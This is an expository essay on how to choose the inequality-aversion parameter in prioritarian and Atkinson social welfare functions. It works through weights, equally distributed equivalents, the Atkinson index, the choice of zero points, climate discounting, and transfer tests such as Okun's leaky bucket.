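# Choosing the Inequality-Aversion Parameter in Priority-Weighted Social Welfare Functions

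## What the inequality-aversion parameter does

A social welfare function is a rule that combines each person's level of income, health or overall wellbeing into a single score, which can be used to rank the outcomes of different policies. According to Adler and Norheim in *Prioritarianism in Practice*, in the 1970s these functions took on a central role in welfare economics, tax theory and the measurement of inequality.

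The simplest rule adds up the levels, which is the utilitarian rule when the levels stand for wellbeing. It ignores how wellbeing is distributed, so two people at 10 and 40 score the same as two people at 25 each. Prioritarianism holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) defines it as applying a strictly increasing and strictly concave function to each person's wellbeing, then ranking outcomes by the sum of the results. "Increasing" means that more wellbeing always adds to the score, and "concave" means that each further unit adds less than the one before. The two views disagree about the Pigou-Dalton principle, which says that moving some wellbeing from a better-off person to a worse-off one makes the outcome better if none is lost and the gap between them narrows. Prioritarians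 accept this principle, but utilitarians reject it because the total stays the same.

Derek Parfit brought prioritarianism to wide attention in a 1991 lecture, published as *Equality or Priority?* (Parfit, 2000). He used Thomas Nagel's case of a parent with one healthy child and one child with a serious health condition. If the family moves to the city, where the second child can get treatment, the children's wellbeing will be 20 and 10. If the family moves to the suburb, where the first child would flourish, their wellbeing will be 25 and 9. A utilitarian picks the suburb because total wellbeing is 34 there and 30 in the city. A prioritarian might pick either, depending on how quickly the concave function flattens between 9 and 25. Prioritarianism is therefore a family of rules, which Adler and Norheim describe as ranging from almost no priority for the worse off to almost absolute priority.

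### The isoelastic function

Concave functions come in endless shapes, and anyone who wants to compare actual policies has to settle on one. The usual choice comes from a 1970 paper on income inequality by the British economist Anthony Atkinson. Its class of measures contains a single adjustable number which, as LIS Data Center's *Inequality and economics* (2017) puts it in a memorial essay, makes different views about distributive justice explicit. (Aaberge et al. (2017) add that Atkinson himself would have pointed out that Serge-Christophe Kolm had independently advanced similar ideas.) Written for people with levels x₁, x₂ and so on, the isoelastic or Atkinson function is

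W = sum of xᵢ^(1−ε) / (1−ε), when ε is not 1

W = sum of ln xᵢ, when ε = 1

The number ε (epsilon) is the inequality-aversion parameter. It is zero or positive, and the levels have to be positive too.

Dividing by 1−ε ensures that a larger x gives a higher score. When ε is greater than 1, x^(1−ε) gets smaller as x gets bigger, and dividing by a negative number reverses this. At ε = 2, for example, each person contributes −1/x. All the scores are then negative, but this isn't a problem because only their order matters.

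The logarithm replaces the first formula at ε = 1, where that formula would divide by zero. It is the natural replacement because it is the limit of an equivalent formula. Subtracting the constant 1/(1−ε) from everyone's term does not change any ranking of a fixed population, and the resulting term, (x^(1−ε) − 1)/(1−ε), approaches ln x as ε approaches 1.

In *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, Adler and Treich (2015) favour this functional form because it is the only prioritarian one whose ranking of outcomes never changes when everybody's level is multiplied by the same positive number. The negative exponential, −exp(−kx), is also increasing and concave, but the relative weight it gives two people depends on the absolute gap between them, so switching from pounds to pence could reverse a ranking unless k is also rescaled. The argument is stronger for wellbeing, which has no natural unit.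 Two wellbeing scales that agree on every comparison of levels, differences and ratios seem to contain the same information, and Adler and Treich find it hard to see what further fact could justify ranking outcomes differently under one than under the other.

The property has a price. Ratios make sense only if the scale has a meaningful zero, which incomes have and wellbeing numbers often lack.

### From the formula to weights

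The score is hard to interpret directly. It is easier to ask how much the score rises when one person gets a small extra amount. The answer is the slope of that person's term, and differentiating x^(1−ε)/(1−ε) gives

weight on an extra unit at level x = x^(−ε)

The logarithm fits the same rule, since its slope is 1/x. For a poorer person at level p and a richer person at level r, dividing one weight by the other gives

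weight on the poorer person relative to the richer = (r/p)^ε

The relative weight depends only on the ratio of the two levels. Someone on 10,000 has the same priority over someone on 40,000 as someone on 10 has over someone on 40, and in both cases the relative weight is 4^ε. An extra unit counts twice as much when it goes to the poorer person if ε = 0.5, four times as much if ε = 1, sixteen times if ε = 2, and sixty-four times if ε = 3. Each increase of 1 in ε multiplies this weight by four, so a disagreement between ε = 1 and ε = 3 can be a very large disagreement about policy.

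These weights hold for small changes. A large transfer changes the levels as it proceeds, so the first unit does more good than the last.

When ε = 0, every weight is 1 and the function is a plain sum. This is utilitarianism if the function is applied to wellbeing. If it is applied to income, an extra pound counts the same whoever gets it.

At ε = 1 the weight is inversely proportional to the level, so equal percentage gains count equally. A one per cent gain is 0.1 for the person at 10 and 0.4 for the person at 40, and multiplying by their weights of 1/10 and 1/40 gives 0.01 in both cases. When ε is below 1, a given percentage gain adds more to the score if it goes to the richer person, because the larger absolute amount outweighs the lower weight, while above 1 it adds more if it goes to the poorer person. Someone who favours ε = 0.5 therefore gives more weight to an extra pound for the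 poorer person, but would still prefer a one per cent rise for the richer person to a one per cent rise for the poorer one.

As ε grows without limit, the weight on the worst-off person far exceeds all the others. At ε = 10, the person at 10 has more than a million times the weight of the person at 40. Adler and Treich note that the ranking approaches leximin, the rule that compares outcomes by the position of the worst off and considers the second worst off only to break a tie. Economists often call this the Rawlsian case, after the philosopher John Rawls.

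### The equally distributed equivalent and the Atkinson index

Weights describe small changes. To judge a whole distribution, Atkinson asked a different question: what level, if everyone had it, would be exactly as good as the unequal distribution that actually exists? This is the equally distributed equivalent. Gaspar, Mauro and Poghosyan (2017), in *Lessons from the Old Masters on Assessing Equity and Efficiency*, an International Monetary Fund primer, recommend it to policymakers partly because it comes out in money rather than in abstract units of welfare. With n people it is

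equally distributed equivalent = [(1/n) × sum of xᵢ^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε))

and at ε = 1 it is the geometric mean, the nth root of all the levels multiplied together.

For the pair (10, 40) with ε = 0.5, the exponent 1−ε is one half, so the calculation uses square roots. The square roots of 10 and 40 are about 3.16 and 6.32. Their average is about 4.74, and squaring this gives 22.5. An evaluator with ε = 0.5 is therefore indifferent between the original pair, whose mean is 25, and a world in which both people have 22.5. At ε = 1 the equivalent is the square root of 10 × 40, which is 20. At ε = 2 it is the harmonic mean, 2/(1/10 + 1/40), which is 16.

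The Atkinson index expresses the gap between the mean and the equivalent as a share of the mean:

Atkinson index = 1 − (equally distributed equivalent / mean)

The Atkinson index is the fraction of the total that could be lost without reducing social welfare if the rest were divided equally. For the distribution (10, 40) at ε = 1, the index is 0.20, so the evaluator would accept a fall in the total from 50 to 40 in exchange for perfect equality.

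| ε | Weight on the person at 10 relative to the person at 40 | Equally distributed equivalent of (10, 40) | Atkinson index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 22.5 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 4 | 20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 0.36 |
| growing without limit | growing without limit | approaches 10 | approaches 0.60 |

Every row uses the same distribution and differs only in ε, the evaluator's aversion to inequality, so an Atkinson index quoted without its ε is close to meaningless.

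A lower index is not in itself an improvement. If the person at 40 lost 30 units and nobody gained them, the index would drop to zero, but the equally distributed equivalent would also drop, from 20 to 10 at ε = 1. The equivalent is the quantity to maximize. It equals the mean multiplied by one minus the index, so it accounts for both the total and its distribution.

The choice of ε can make a large difference in real distributions. Gaspar and colleagues used household surveys to compute equivalents for 139 countries in 2015, in dollars adjusted for price differences. Mean income per person in the United States was $24,128. The equivalent was $20,880 at ε = 0.5 (an Atkinson index of about 13 per cent) and $7,985 at ε = 2 (about 67 per cent). Sweden's mean was lower, at $18,495, but its index rises only from about 6 to 24 per cent over the same range, and by ε = 1.5 its equivalent is higher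 than that of the United States.

The steep American fall is partly due to the heavy weight on very low incomes. At ε = 2, a person with income x contributes −1/x, so one recorded income of $100 lowers the score as much as a hundred incomes of $10,000. A few very low incomes in a survey can therefore change the result substantially, whether or not they reflect anyone's actual living standard.

### Whose aversion it is

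The term "inequality aversion" is slightly misleading for a prioritarian, because it suggests a dislike of gaps between people. On the prioritarian view, benefits to badly off people matter more because of how low those people's own level is, and would matter just as much if no one else were better off. Parfit compared this to breathing at high altitude. People up a mountain find it harder to breathe, and they would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down.

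An egalitarian, who thinks inequality is bad in itself, can also use this function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a theorem that any prioritarian ranking can be rewritten as total wellbeing minus some measure of inequality. For (10, 40) at ε = 1, twice the equivalent is 40, which is the total of 50 less a penalty of 10. The egalitarian and the prioritarian can agree on ε even though the egalitarian interprets the 10 as the badness of the gap and the prioritarian interprets it as the lower importance of benefits to someone already at 40.

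Behavioural economists use nearly the same phrase for something else, and the confusion here is more serious. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), set out to explain why people in laboratory games turn down unfair offers and punish free riders at a cost to themselves. They proposed that a player with payoff x, facing another with payoff y, has the utility

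x − α × (the amount by which y exceeds x, if it does) − β × (the amount by which x exceeds y, if it does)

Here α measures how much the player minds being behind and β how much they mind being ahead, with α at least as large as β. Fehr and Schmidt call this inequity aversion "self-centered" because the player cares about gaps between their own payoff and other people's, but not about gaps among the others.

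The parameter ε describes the inequality aversion of an evaluator who is not part of the distribution. *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) refers to the relative inequality aversion of a "judge". Adler and Treich express this impartiality as an axiom called anonymity, under which two outcomes are equally good if they contain the same levels and differ only in who occupies them. The evaluator therefore treats (10, 40) and (40, 10) as equally good, although they are very different to a player in one of Fehr and Schmidt's games.

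The two kinds of aversion can also lead to opposite judgments of the same change. Fehr and Schmidt think that some people have an α as high as 4. If such a person has 10 and someone else has 40, a move to (9, 38) raises the first person's utility from −110 to −107 by the formula, so this person would pay to make the other poorer. An evaluator using the isoelastic function rejects the change at every value of ε, since both people lose. Estimates of α and β from bargaining games therefore cannot be used directly as values of ε. *Attitudes to Income Inequality*, a review of experiments and surveys, makes the same distinction between a disinterested "normative" view of inequality and a "comparative" one, which depends on how a person's own income compares with other people's.

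### What the axioms leave open

A rule for ranking outcomes is prioritarian if it meets five conditions. It must favor any change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off, ignore people's identities, and satisfy the Pigou-Dalton principle. It must also disregard people whom the decision does not affect, and its ranking must not jump when wellbeing levels change slightly. If the ranking must also not depend on the unit used to measure wellbeing, only the isoelastic family of functions remains.

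Pigou-Dalton rules out ε = 0, but every positive value satisfies all the axioms, so they don't determine which one to use. Parfit had observed that giving more weight to benefits to the worse off does not settle how much more, and that sufficiently large benefits to better-off people could still outweigh benefits to the worse off: "To decide what would be sufficient, we must simply use our judgement."

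The case of the two children illustrates that judgement. If we take the wellbeing numbers at face value, the isoelastic function ranks the suburb higher at ε = 1 and the city very slightly higher at ε = 2. The ranking switches at about ε = 1.88. A parent who feels sure that the family should move to the city has in effect accepted a value above that, which gives the child at wellbeing 10 at least 3.7 times the weight of the child at 20.

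## Deciding whether the parameter applies to income, health or wellbeing

The value of 1.88 used to decide the case of the two children was an aversion to inequality in wellbeing. The same value would mean something quite different if it applied to their incomes as adults or their years in good health, because the relative weight on a worse-off person is (r/p)^ε, and the ratio r/p between the two people's levels depends on what you are measuring.

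Healthy life expectancy is the number of years a person can expect to live in good health. If it is 62 years in one group and 74 in another, most people would find the gap shocking, but the ratio is only 1.19. At ε = 1, an extra healthy year for the worse-off group therefore counts only 1.19 times as much as one for the better-off group. Raising this relative weight to about 7 requires ε = 11. But if two people's incomes differ fourfold, ε = 11 makes an extra unit of income for the poorer person count 4^11, or more than four million, times as much as one for the richer person.

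An ε of 11 is fairly moderate for healthy life expectancy but extreme for income. Surveys about health produce values of about this size. Under the Atkinson index, an evaluator with ε = 11 would accept a fall in average healthy life from 68 years to about 65.4, or 4 per cent, to close the gap between two equally large groups. The same evaluator would give up 57 per cent of total income to equalize incomes of 10 and 40. At those incomes, an ε of about 1.4 is enough to give the poorer group seven times the weight of the richer one.

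Even the choice between income and consumption can change ε. Climate models usually apply ε to consumption, but almost all the estimates collected from surveys and government policies in *Inequality aversion for climate policy* (Del Campo, Anthoff and Kornek, 2021) concern income. The two give the same ε if everyone saves the same share of their income. If someone on 40,000 saves a quarter of it and someone on 10,000 saves nothing, their consumption differs threefold rather than fourfold. An evaluator who wants the poorer person's extra dollar to count eight times as much as the richer person's then needs ε = 1.5 on income but about 1.9 on consumption. Another option is equivalent income, which is income adjusted for health and other things that people don't buy in markets. Fleurbaey and Zambrano (2024) note in *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion* that the same functions can be applied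 to it.

The time span also matters. If two people alternate between earning 10 and 40, with one earning 10 whenever the other earns 40, they are very unequal in any given year but equal over their lives. Prioritarians usually apply the priority to lifetime wellbeing. The main argument for this, which the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve sets out in a review of Adler's book *Well-Being and Fair Distribution*, is that a loss in one period of a person's life can be worth a larger gain in another (Voorhoeve, in *Matthew D. Adler*). An evaluator who gave priority to bad periods might reject such a change even though it left the person better off overall and affected nobody else.

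### Two reasons for favouring the poor

People who agree that a poor person's dollar should count for more may have different reasons. One is that the dollar does more for her. In a comparison from *Distributional weighting and welfare/equity tradeoffs* (Acland and Greenberg, 2023), an extra $100 a month might pay for a third daily meal for someone living on $10,000 a year, and for one nice evening out for someone on $100,000. The elasticity of marginal utility, η (eta), measures how quickly this effect fades as income rises. At η = 1, a dollar adds four times as much wellbeing at an income of $10,000 as at $40,000.

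The other is the prioritarian's reason, that her wellbeing has priority. Here ε applies to wellbeing, after η has already done its work.

A utilitarian accepts only the first reason but still gives more weight to income gains for poorer people. At η = 2, a utilitarian gives a small income gain for a person on 10,000 sixteen times the weight of the same gain for a person on 40,000.

Acland and Greenberg call the two kinds of weight "utility-weights" and "equity-weights". They think analysts should apply utility-weights, because how much a dollar does for people is a technical question, but should leave equity-weights, which express priority for the worse off, to democratically accountable decision makers. They worry that a single weighted total hides what a policy does. Suppose one policy raises the wellbeing of the wealthy by 100 units and lowers that of the poor by 25, while another lowers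 the wellbeing of the wealthy by 100 and raises that of the poor by 75. If the wellbeing of the poor counts double, both policies score 50. A decision maker who sees only the scores can't tell that the first policy raises total wellbeing and widens the gap, while the second lowers total wellbeing and narrows the gap.

In *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, Hammitt (2026) denies that choosing η is a technical matter. He argues that economists make a logical mistake when they estimate η from people's choices about risk, as they often do. Suppose someone is indifferent between 20,000 for certain and an even chance of 10,000 or 40,000. This fits logarithmic utility, because the average of ln 10,000 and ln 40,000 is ln 20,000. It fits equally well if her wellbeing rises linearly with income and she dislikes risks to her wellbeing. Both descriptions could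 match all her choices between gambles, yet η is 1 in the first and 0 in the second.

Adler and the philosopher John Broome avoid this problem by also assuming the Bernoulli axiom, under which people are neutral towards risk in wellbeing itself, which rules out the second description. The assumption is reasonable, but observing more choices won't show whether it is true, and Hammitt concludes that the choice of weights has to rest on judgement. This objection doesn't remove the distinction between the two reasons, but it does undermine Acland and Greenberg's division of labour, because the analyst who picks η is making a contestable judgement too.

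### Combining η and ε

For a small change in someone's income, the full weight is the product of the two effects:

weight on an extra dollar = wellbeing the dollar adds × priority of that wellbeing

Suppose that η is below 1 and that wellbeing at income x is w = x^(1−η)/(1−η), which is zero when income is zero. The slope of this function is x^(−η), so that is how much wellbeing the dollar adds. The priority is w^(−ε). Since w is proportional to x^(1−η), the priority is proportional to x^(−ε(1−η)). Multiplying the two means adding the exponents:

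weight on an extra dollar at income x is proportional to x^(−[η + ε(1−η)])

Adler and Treich derive the same combined exponent when working out how a prioritarian planner would divide consumption between two periods. With η = 0.5 and ε = 2, the exponent is 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5. For incomes of 10,000 and 40,000, an extra dollar for the poorer person therefore gets 4^1.5, or 8, times the weight of an extra dollar for the richer person, because it raises wellbeing twice as much and each unit of that gain gets four times the priority.

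A utilitarian with η = 1.5 would use the same weights, and so would someone who thinks a dollar does equal good at every income and sets ε = 1.5. You can't tell from an exponent of 1.5 on income which of these views its user holds, so it shouldn't be used in a formula for wellbeing as if it measured only priority.

One minus the combined exponent equals (1−η)(1−ε), so when ε = 1, the combined exponent is 1 whatever η is. When ε is above 1, a higher η *lowers* the weight on the poor, which few people would guess. At ε = 2, for example, the combined exponent falls from 1.5 to 1.1 as η rises from 0.5 to 0.9. This happens because a high η shrinks the proportional differences in wellbeing between rich and poor. At η = 0.9, someone with four times the income has only about 15 per cent more wellbeing, so giving priority to the worse off adds little weight. Whether that is believable depends on the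 assumption that wellbeing is zero at an income of zero.

### Choosing the zero of wellbeing

That assumption fails once η reaches 1. At η = 1, wellbeing is ln x, which falls without limit as income approaches zero. It is negative for incomes below one unit, and the unit could be a dollar or a thousand dollars. Above η = 1, the formula x^(1−η)/(1−η) is negative at every income. The isoelastic function requires positive numbers, so neither formula can be used with it. This is the usual case, since the average estimate of η in Acland and Greenberg's analysis of 158 studies is 1.61.

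Adler and Treich's remedy is to choose a "zero bundle", a set of circumstances that counts as zero wellbeing, and to measure everyone's wellbeing from there. In the simplest case it is just an income, z. With logarithmic utility, wellbeing becomes ln x − ln z, and the weight on an extra dollar is

(1/x) × [ln(x/z)]^(−ε)

Prioritarians have to make this choice because subtracting the same constant from everyone's wellbeing changes the ratios between people's wellbeing levels. Utilitarians don't, because the subtraction leaves the ranking by total wellbeing unchanged for a fixed population. The table uses ε = 1 and incomes of 10,000 and 40,000.

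| Income at which wellbeing is zero | Wellbeing at 10,000 | Wellbeing at 40,000 | Weight on the poorer person's dollar relative to the richer person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.21 | 10.60 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.30 | 3.69 | 6.4 |
| 5,000 | 0.69 | 2.08 | 12 |
| 9,000 | 0.11 | 1.49 | 57 |

In every row, the two people are 1.39 units of wellbeing apart and a utilitarian would use a relative weight of 4. Any excess over 4 comes from priority, and its size depends heavily on z even though ε is constant.

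A single exponent on income also no longer reproduces these weights at every income. Adler and Treich's formula for the discount rate implies that, with logarithmic utility, the exponent near income x is 1 + ε/ln(x/z), where z is the income at which utility is zero. With ε = 1 and z = 5,000, the exponent is about 2.4 at an income of 10,000 and 1.5 at 40,000. Someone who replaces the two-stage calculation with a single ε on income will therefore get some of the weights wrong.

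Two features of the isoelastic function limit where the zero of wellbeing can be set. As a person's wellbeing approaches zero, the weight on helping them grows without limit for any positive ε. Adler and Treich call the zero bundle a point of absolute priority. The function also can't rank outcomes in which anyone falls below zero. Adler and Treich suggest putting the zero at or below subsistence, the lowest consumption at which a person can stay alive, though they accept that this is open to dispute and may produce strange ratios between better lives. Adler's book, as Voorhoeve explains, instead sets the zero at a life that an evaluator, thinking only of the person living it, would rank as neither better nor worse than that person's never existing.

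The two tests can disagree. Some people close to subsistence may have lives well worth living, and a person with plenty of money may have a terrible one. Setting the zero very low, so that nobody falls below it, makes priority almost disappear, as the first row of the table shows. Raising ε could restore it, so the zero and ε have to be chosen together. The case of the two children is also sensitive to where the zero is placed. Adding 10 to all four wellbeing numbers leaves every gain and loss unchanged, but it raises the value of ε at which the city overtakes the suburb from about 1.88 to about 3.2.

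The choice of zero also matters for years of healthy life, even though they have an obvious zero. If an analyst counted only the healthy years after age 50, 62 and 74 years would become 12 and 24, and at ε = 11 the relative weight would rise from 7 to 2,048.

### Relative and absolute aversion

The negative exponential function, mentioned earlier as an alternative to the isoelastic one, avoids the problem of the zero. Fleurbaey and Zambrano call it the Kolm-Pollak form, and for levels x₁, x₂ and so on it is

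W = sum of −e^(−k·xᵢ), with k greater than 0

The slope of each term is proportional to e^(−k·x), which gives

weight on the poorer person relative to the richer = e^(k(r−p))

In the Kolm-Pollak form, the relative weight depends on the absolute gap, r − p, instead of the ratio. Adding the same amount to everyone doesn't change the relative weight, so the evaluator doesn't need to define a zero point and can include negative levels. For healthy life expectancies of 62 and 74 years, k = 0.162 per year gives a relative weight of about 7, as does ε = 11 in the isoelastic form. If healthy life expectancies were 32 and 44 years, the gap would still be 12 years and the Kolm-Pollak weight would still be about 7, but the isoelastic weight would be about 33.

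The drawback, as with pounds and pence, is that k has units, whereas ε is a pure number. A k of 0.162 per year is 0.0135 per month, and an analyst who switched the data to months but forgot to convert k would get a relative weight of more than thirteen billion. With incomes, k also has to change with inflation. Nobody can judge whether a k of 0.162 is high or low without knowing its unit.

An evaluator therefore has to fix either a zero or a unit. Adler and Treich's argument against relying on a unit is weaker for healthy life than for wellbeing, because everybody agrees on what a year is. For healthy life, the choice between a zero and a unit depends more on whether a 12-year gap seems worse when both lives are short.

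### Inequality, risk and time

Many economic models, especially models of climate policy, use one number, η, to set aversion to inequality between people, aversion to inequality over time and aversion to risk. They add up the utility of everyone's consumption at every date, with a discount for later dates, and utility takes the form c^(1−η)/(1−η). Because this function is curved, a dollar counts for less when it goes to a richer person today or to a richer future generation. If the model averages over uncertain outcomes, a dollar also counts for less in a lucky outcome than in an unlucky one. The three aversions are therefore equal in the model, whether or not its builders believe they are the same thing.

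This causes trouble in climate policy because raising η to give more weight to poor countries also gives less weight to future generations if they are richer. If consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, people a century from now will be about 7.2 times as rich as we are. With no discount for time itself, a dollar of climate damage to them counts for about a seventh of a dollar today at η = 1 and about a fiftieth at η = 2. For a country with a quarter of the reference income, raising η from 1 to 2 increases the weight on a dollar of damage from 4 to 16.

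Anthoff and Emmerling (2016), in *Inequality and the Social Cost of Carbon*, separate the two in two steps. They first calculate the equally distributed equivalent across regions at each date, using one parameter (ε here). Then they add up the equivalents over time, using another (θ, or theta, here):

W = sum over dates of population × equivalent^(1−θ)/(1−θ) × discount factor

Suppose two equally populous regions have consumption of 10 and 40 today and 20 and 80 later. With ε = 2 and θ = 1, an extra dollar counts sixteen times as much in the poorer region as in the richer one at either date. The equivalents are 16 today and 32 later, and before discounting, a one-unit rise in today's equivalent counts twice as much as the same rise in the later one. Setting ε = θ gives the standard model, and ε = 0 ignores inequality between regions.

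Anthoff and Emmerling used this function to estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the monetary value of the harm from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. From the perspective of the United States, their central estimate was about 2.5 times the estimate without inequality weights. Earlier studies that used a single parameter had found a larger effect.

People's attitudes to risk, inequality and time seem to differ. In *Siblings, not triplets*, Giles Atkinson, Dietz and colleagues (2009) surveyed more than 3,000 people and found that their preferences over the three were only weakly correlated. In *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited*, Kimball, Reck and colleagues (2024) used hypothetical choices to estimate several kinds of curvature, including attitudes to risk, to timing and to inequality between a poor and a rich family. The medians ranged from 0.6 to 13.2. These results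 are good evidence against using a number estimated from one kind of choice for another. They are weaker evidence about what an impartial evaluator should do, since the people surveyed might be inconsistent.

The best argument for a single value concerns inequality over time and rests on impartiality. The people alive in a hundred years will be different people from us. If the gap between two people alive today justifies giving the worse-off one a certain priority, it is hard to see why the same gap between two people born a century apart should justify more or less. Del Campo and colleagues acknowledge this argument, although their review covers only inequality at a single date.

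Separate parameters also create a technical problem. When ε and θ differ, the weight on one region's future damage depends on the equivalent for the whole world at that date, and so on people the damage doesn't affect. This violates the condition that a ranking should disregard anyone the decision doesn't affect. In a related result, *Unequal inequality aversion within and among countries and generations* shows that a social welfare function can treat inequality within countries as worse than inequality between countries or generations only in a limited way. The parameters that achieve this may have counterintuitive relative sizes.

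Using a single value for both inequality and risk is much harder to defend. Voorhoeve illustrates the difference with two gambles. Without a gamble, Arthur and Bob each have wellbeing of 0.8 for certain. The first gamble gives Arthur an even chance of rising to 1 or falling to, say, 0.65, and leaves Bob at 0.8. In the second, there is an even chance that either Bob rises to 1 or Arthur falls to 0.65, while the other person stays at 0.8. If we ignore who gets what, both gambles have the same possible outcomes: one person at 1 and the other at 0.8, or one at 0.65 and the other at 0.8. An evaluator who maximizes the expected value of the isoelastic function must therefore accept both gambles or reject both. This evaluator would accept them at ε = 1 and reject them at ε = 2.

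But Arthur could reasonably want the first gamble, because it raises his expected wellbeing from 0.8 to 0.825 and affects nobody else. In the second gamble, he bears all the risk and Bob gets all the benefit. Voorhoeve concludes that, for some sizes of loss, it is permissible to choose the first gamble and wrong to choose the second. No single value of ε can support both conclusions when the evaluator applies it in this way.

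Adler and Treich also warn against confusing ε with risk aversion, which describes what people want for themselves. Under the Bernoulli axiom, a person's choices about risky income are evidence about η, not about how much priority her wellbeing should have over someone else's. The UK government uses separate values for discounting the future and for weighting costs and benefits by income.

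## Testing a value against trade-offs between two people

After deciding what ε applies to, an evaluator still has to choose its value. Hardly anyone has intuitions about exponents, but people do have opinions about cases in which one person gains and another loses. Every value of ε implies a verdict on every such case, so an evaluator can check whether they accept the verdicts a value implies. They can also start with a verdict they feel sure of and work out which values of ε fit it, as the parent of the two children did. The tests below mostly use incomes, but the arithmetic is the same for health and wellbeing.

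### The leaky bucket

In 1975 the economist Arthur Okun asked readers to imagine one family with an income of $45,000 and four with $5,000 each. The government could tax the rich family $4,000 and divide the money among the poor ones, but would have to carry it in a leaky bucket. The leak stands for administrative costs and for the work people stop doing when taxes and benefits weaken their incentives. Okun asked how much could leak out before the reader would call off the transfer. Atkinson had already used the same kind of thought experiment to explain his parameter, according to *Interpreting inequality measures and changes in inequality*, a New Zealand Treasury working paper.

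To find the limit for a given ε, take a small amount t from a richer person at level r. Each unit has a weight of r^(−ε), so the score falls by t × r^(−ε). If a share b leaks away, the poorer person at level p receives (1−b) × t, which raises the score by (1−b) × t × p^(−ε). The transfer breaks even when the fall equals the rise. The t cancels, leaving 1−b = (p/r)^ε, so

largest tolerable loss = 1 − (p/r)^ε

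| ε | Largest loss if the richer person has twice as much | Largest loss if the richer person has five times as much | Dollars taken from someone five times richer to deliver one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% | 55% | 2.2 |
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 5 |
| 1.3 | 59% | 88% | 8.1 |
| 2 | 75% | 96% | 25 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 99.2% | 125 |

At ε = 1, the share of the money that has to reach the poorer person equals their income divided by the richer person's. If the poorer person has a fifth of the richer person's income, a fifth of the money has to reach them.

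The last column is there because percentages make high values of ε look closer together than they are. Losses of 96 and 99.2 per cent look similar, but the second evaluator would take five times as much from the richer person to deliver the same dollar.

Okun's own limit was a loss of 60 per cent. The rich family had nine times the income of each poor one, so the formula gives ε = 0.42. Gaspar and colleagues calculated ε exactly for a $4,000 tax and got 0.43. The answers differ because the formula holds only for small transfers. The difference hardly matters here, but it can be large in other cases.

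Suppose that ε = 2 and that two people have $10,000 and $20,000. The evaluator would accept a leak of up to 75 per cent on the first dollar transferred from the richer person to the poorer one. If the richer person gives up $4,000, no more than 64 per cent of it may leak, because the gap narrows as the money moves and the later dollars do less good. If the transfer continues until the two are equal, the largest acceptable leak is 50 per cent, which leaves both with $13,333 after the richer person has lost $6,667 and the poorer one has gained $3,333. A researcher who asked about this last transfer and put the answer of 50 per cent into the formula for small transfers would report an ε of 1 instead of 2.

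### Transfers in equal percentages

Okun let the reader choose the size of the leak. Fleurbaey and Michel (2001), in *Transfer principles and inequality aversion, with an application to optimal growth*, studied a principle that sets that size. It holds that lowering the richer person's income by some percentage and raising the poorer person's by the same percentage is always an improvement, provided the richer person doesn't end up below the poorer one.

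If two people have 10 and 40, a 20 per cent transfer takes 8 from the richer person and gives 2 to the poorer one, so three quarters of the money is lost. The principle is therefore much stronger than Pigou-Dalton, which covers only transfers in which no money is lost.

Suppose two people have incomes of 10 and 40, and a transfer raises the poorer person's income by the same percentage that it lowers the richer person's. If the percentage is tiny, the transfer is an improvement for any ε above 1, since equal percentage gains count equally at ε = 1. Larger percentages require a higher ε. A 20 per cent transfer makes things worse at ε = 1, because the product of the two incomes falls from 400 to 384, but it is an improvement at ε = 1.5. A 60 per cent transfer leaves both people with 16, and an evaluator with ε = 1.5 would reject it because the equally distributed equivalent of (10, 40) is 17.8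 at that value.

At ε = 2 the equivalent is exactly 16, so the evaluator is indifferent. This isn't a coincidence. Equal percentages, taken until the two people are level, always leave both of them at the harmonic mean of their starting incomes, which is the equally distributed equivalent at ε = 2. Dubois (2016), in *A note on the normative content of the Atkinson inequality aversion parameter*, proves the general result: the isoelastic function satisfies the principle if and only if ε is above 2. (Fleurbaey and Zambrano put the bound at "at least 2". The two versions differ only over whether the transfer has to be a strict improvement when it ends in equality.)

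Fleurbaey and Michel also considered a milder principle, which calculates the percentages from the final incomes. With 20 per cent, the richer person goes from 40 to 33.3, a loss of 6.7, and the poorer one goes from 10 to 12.5. The leak is 62.5 per cent instead of 75. Dubois shows that the isoelastic function satisfies this version if and only if ε is at least 1.

Dubois tested ε = 1 and ε = 1.5 on incomes in Montpellier, France, in 2012. The transfer takes 4 per cent of income (€1,426) from each household in the ninth income group, which has about €35,600, and gives 4 per cent of income (€472) to each household in the second, which has about €11,800. It lowers social welfare by 0.02 per cent at ε = 1 and raises it by 0.23 per cent at ε = 1.5. If the 4 per cent is instead measured against incomes after the transfer, social welfare rises by 0.02 per cent at ε = 1.

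Fleurbaey and Zambrano use the proportional principle to show how much presentation matters. Many people would find it reasonable to take 5 per cent from someone to give 5 per cent to someone with half as much, because they are used to thinking in percentages. The same people might hesitate to say that a small transfer between those two may waste 75 per cent, even though both judgements correspond to ε = 2.

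The proportional principle is less attractive when the income gap is very wide. If one person has an income of $10 million and another has $10,000, a 1 per cent transfer takes $100,000 from the richer person and gives $100 to the poorer one. Anyone who thinks that is too wasteful has to reject the principle as a general rule, even if they accept it for people whose incomes are closer.

### Bounds from other principles

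Buchholz and Schumacher (2008), in *Discounting and Welfare Analysis over Time*, get bounds on ε by asking what one generation should leave to the next. Suppose the earlier generation has 100 units to consume or invest, and each unit invested gives the later generation m units. An evaluator who maximizes the isoelastic sum will have the later generation consume m^(1/ε) times as much as the earlier one.

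If investment becomes more productive, so that m rises from 2 to 4, the earlier generation's consumption falls from 33 to 20 at ε = 0.5 and rises from 59 to 67 at ε = 2. It loses at ε = 0.5 because the evaluator makes it invest more. At ε = 1, it consumes 50 whatever the productivity. Buchholz and Schumacher think that no generation should lose when productivity rises, and conclude that ε should be above 1.

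They also look for distributions in which neither generation envies the other. In one version, the two generations should use up equal amounts of the original 100 units. With m = 4, the earlier generation then consumes 50 and the later one 200, as an evaluator with ε = 1 would choose. In the other version, people care about status, so each generation compares the ratio of the two consumption levels after adjusting for productivity. The earlier generation then consumes 67 and the later one 133, which corresponds to ε = 2.

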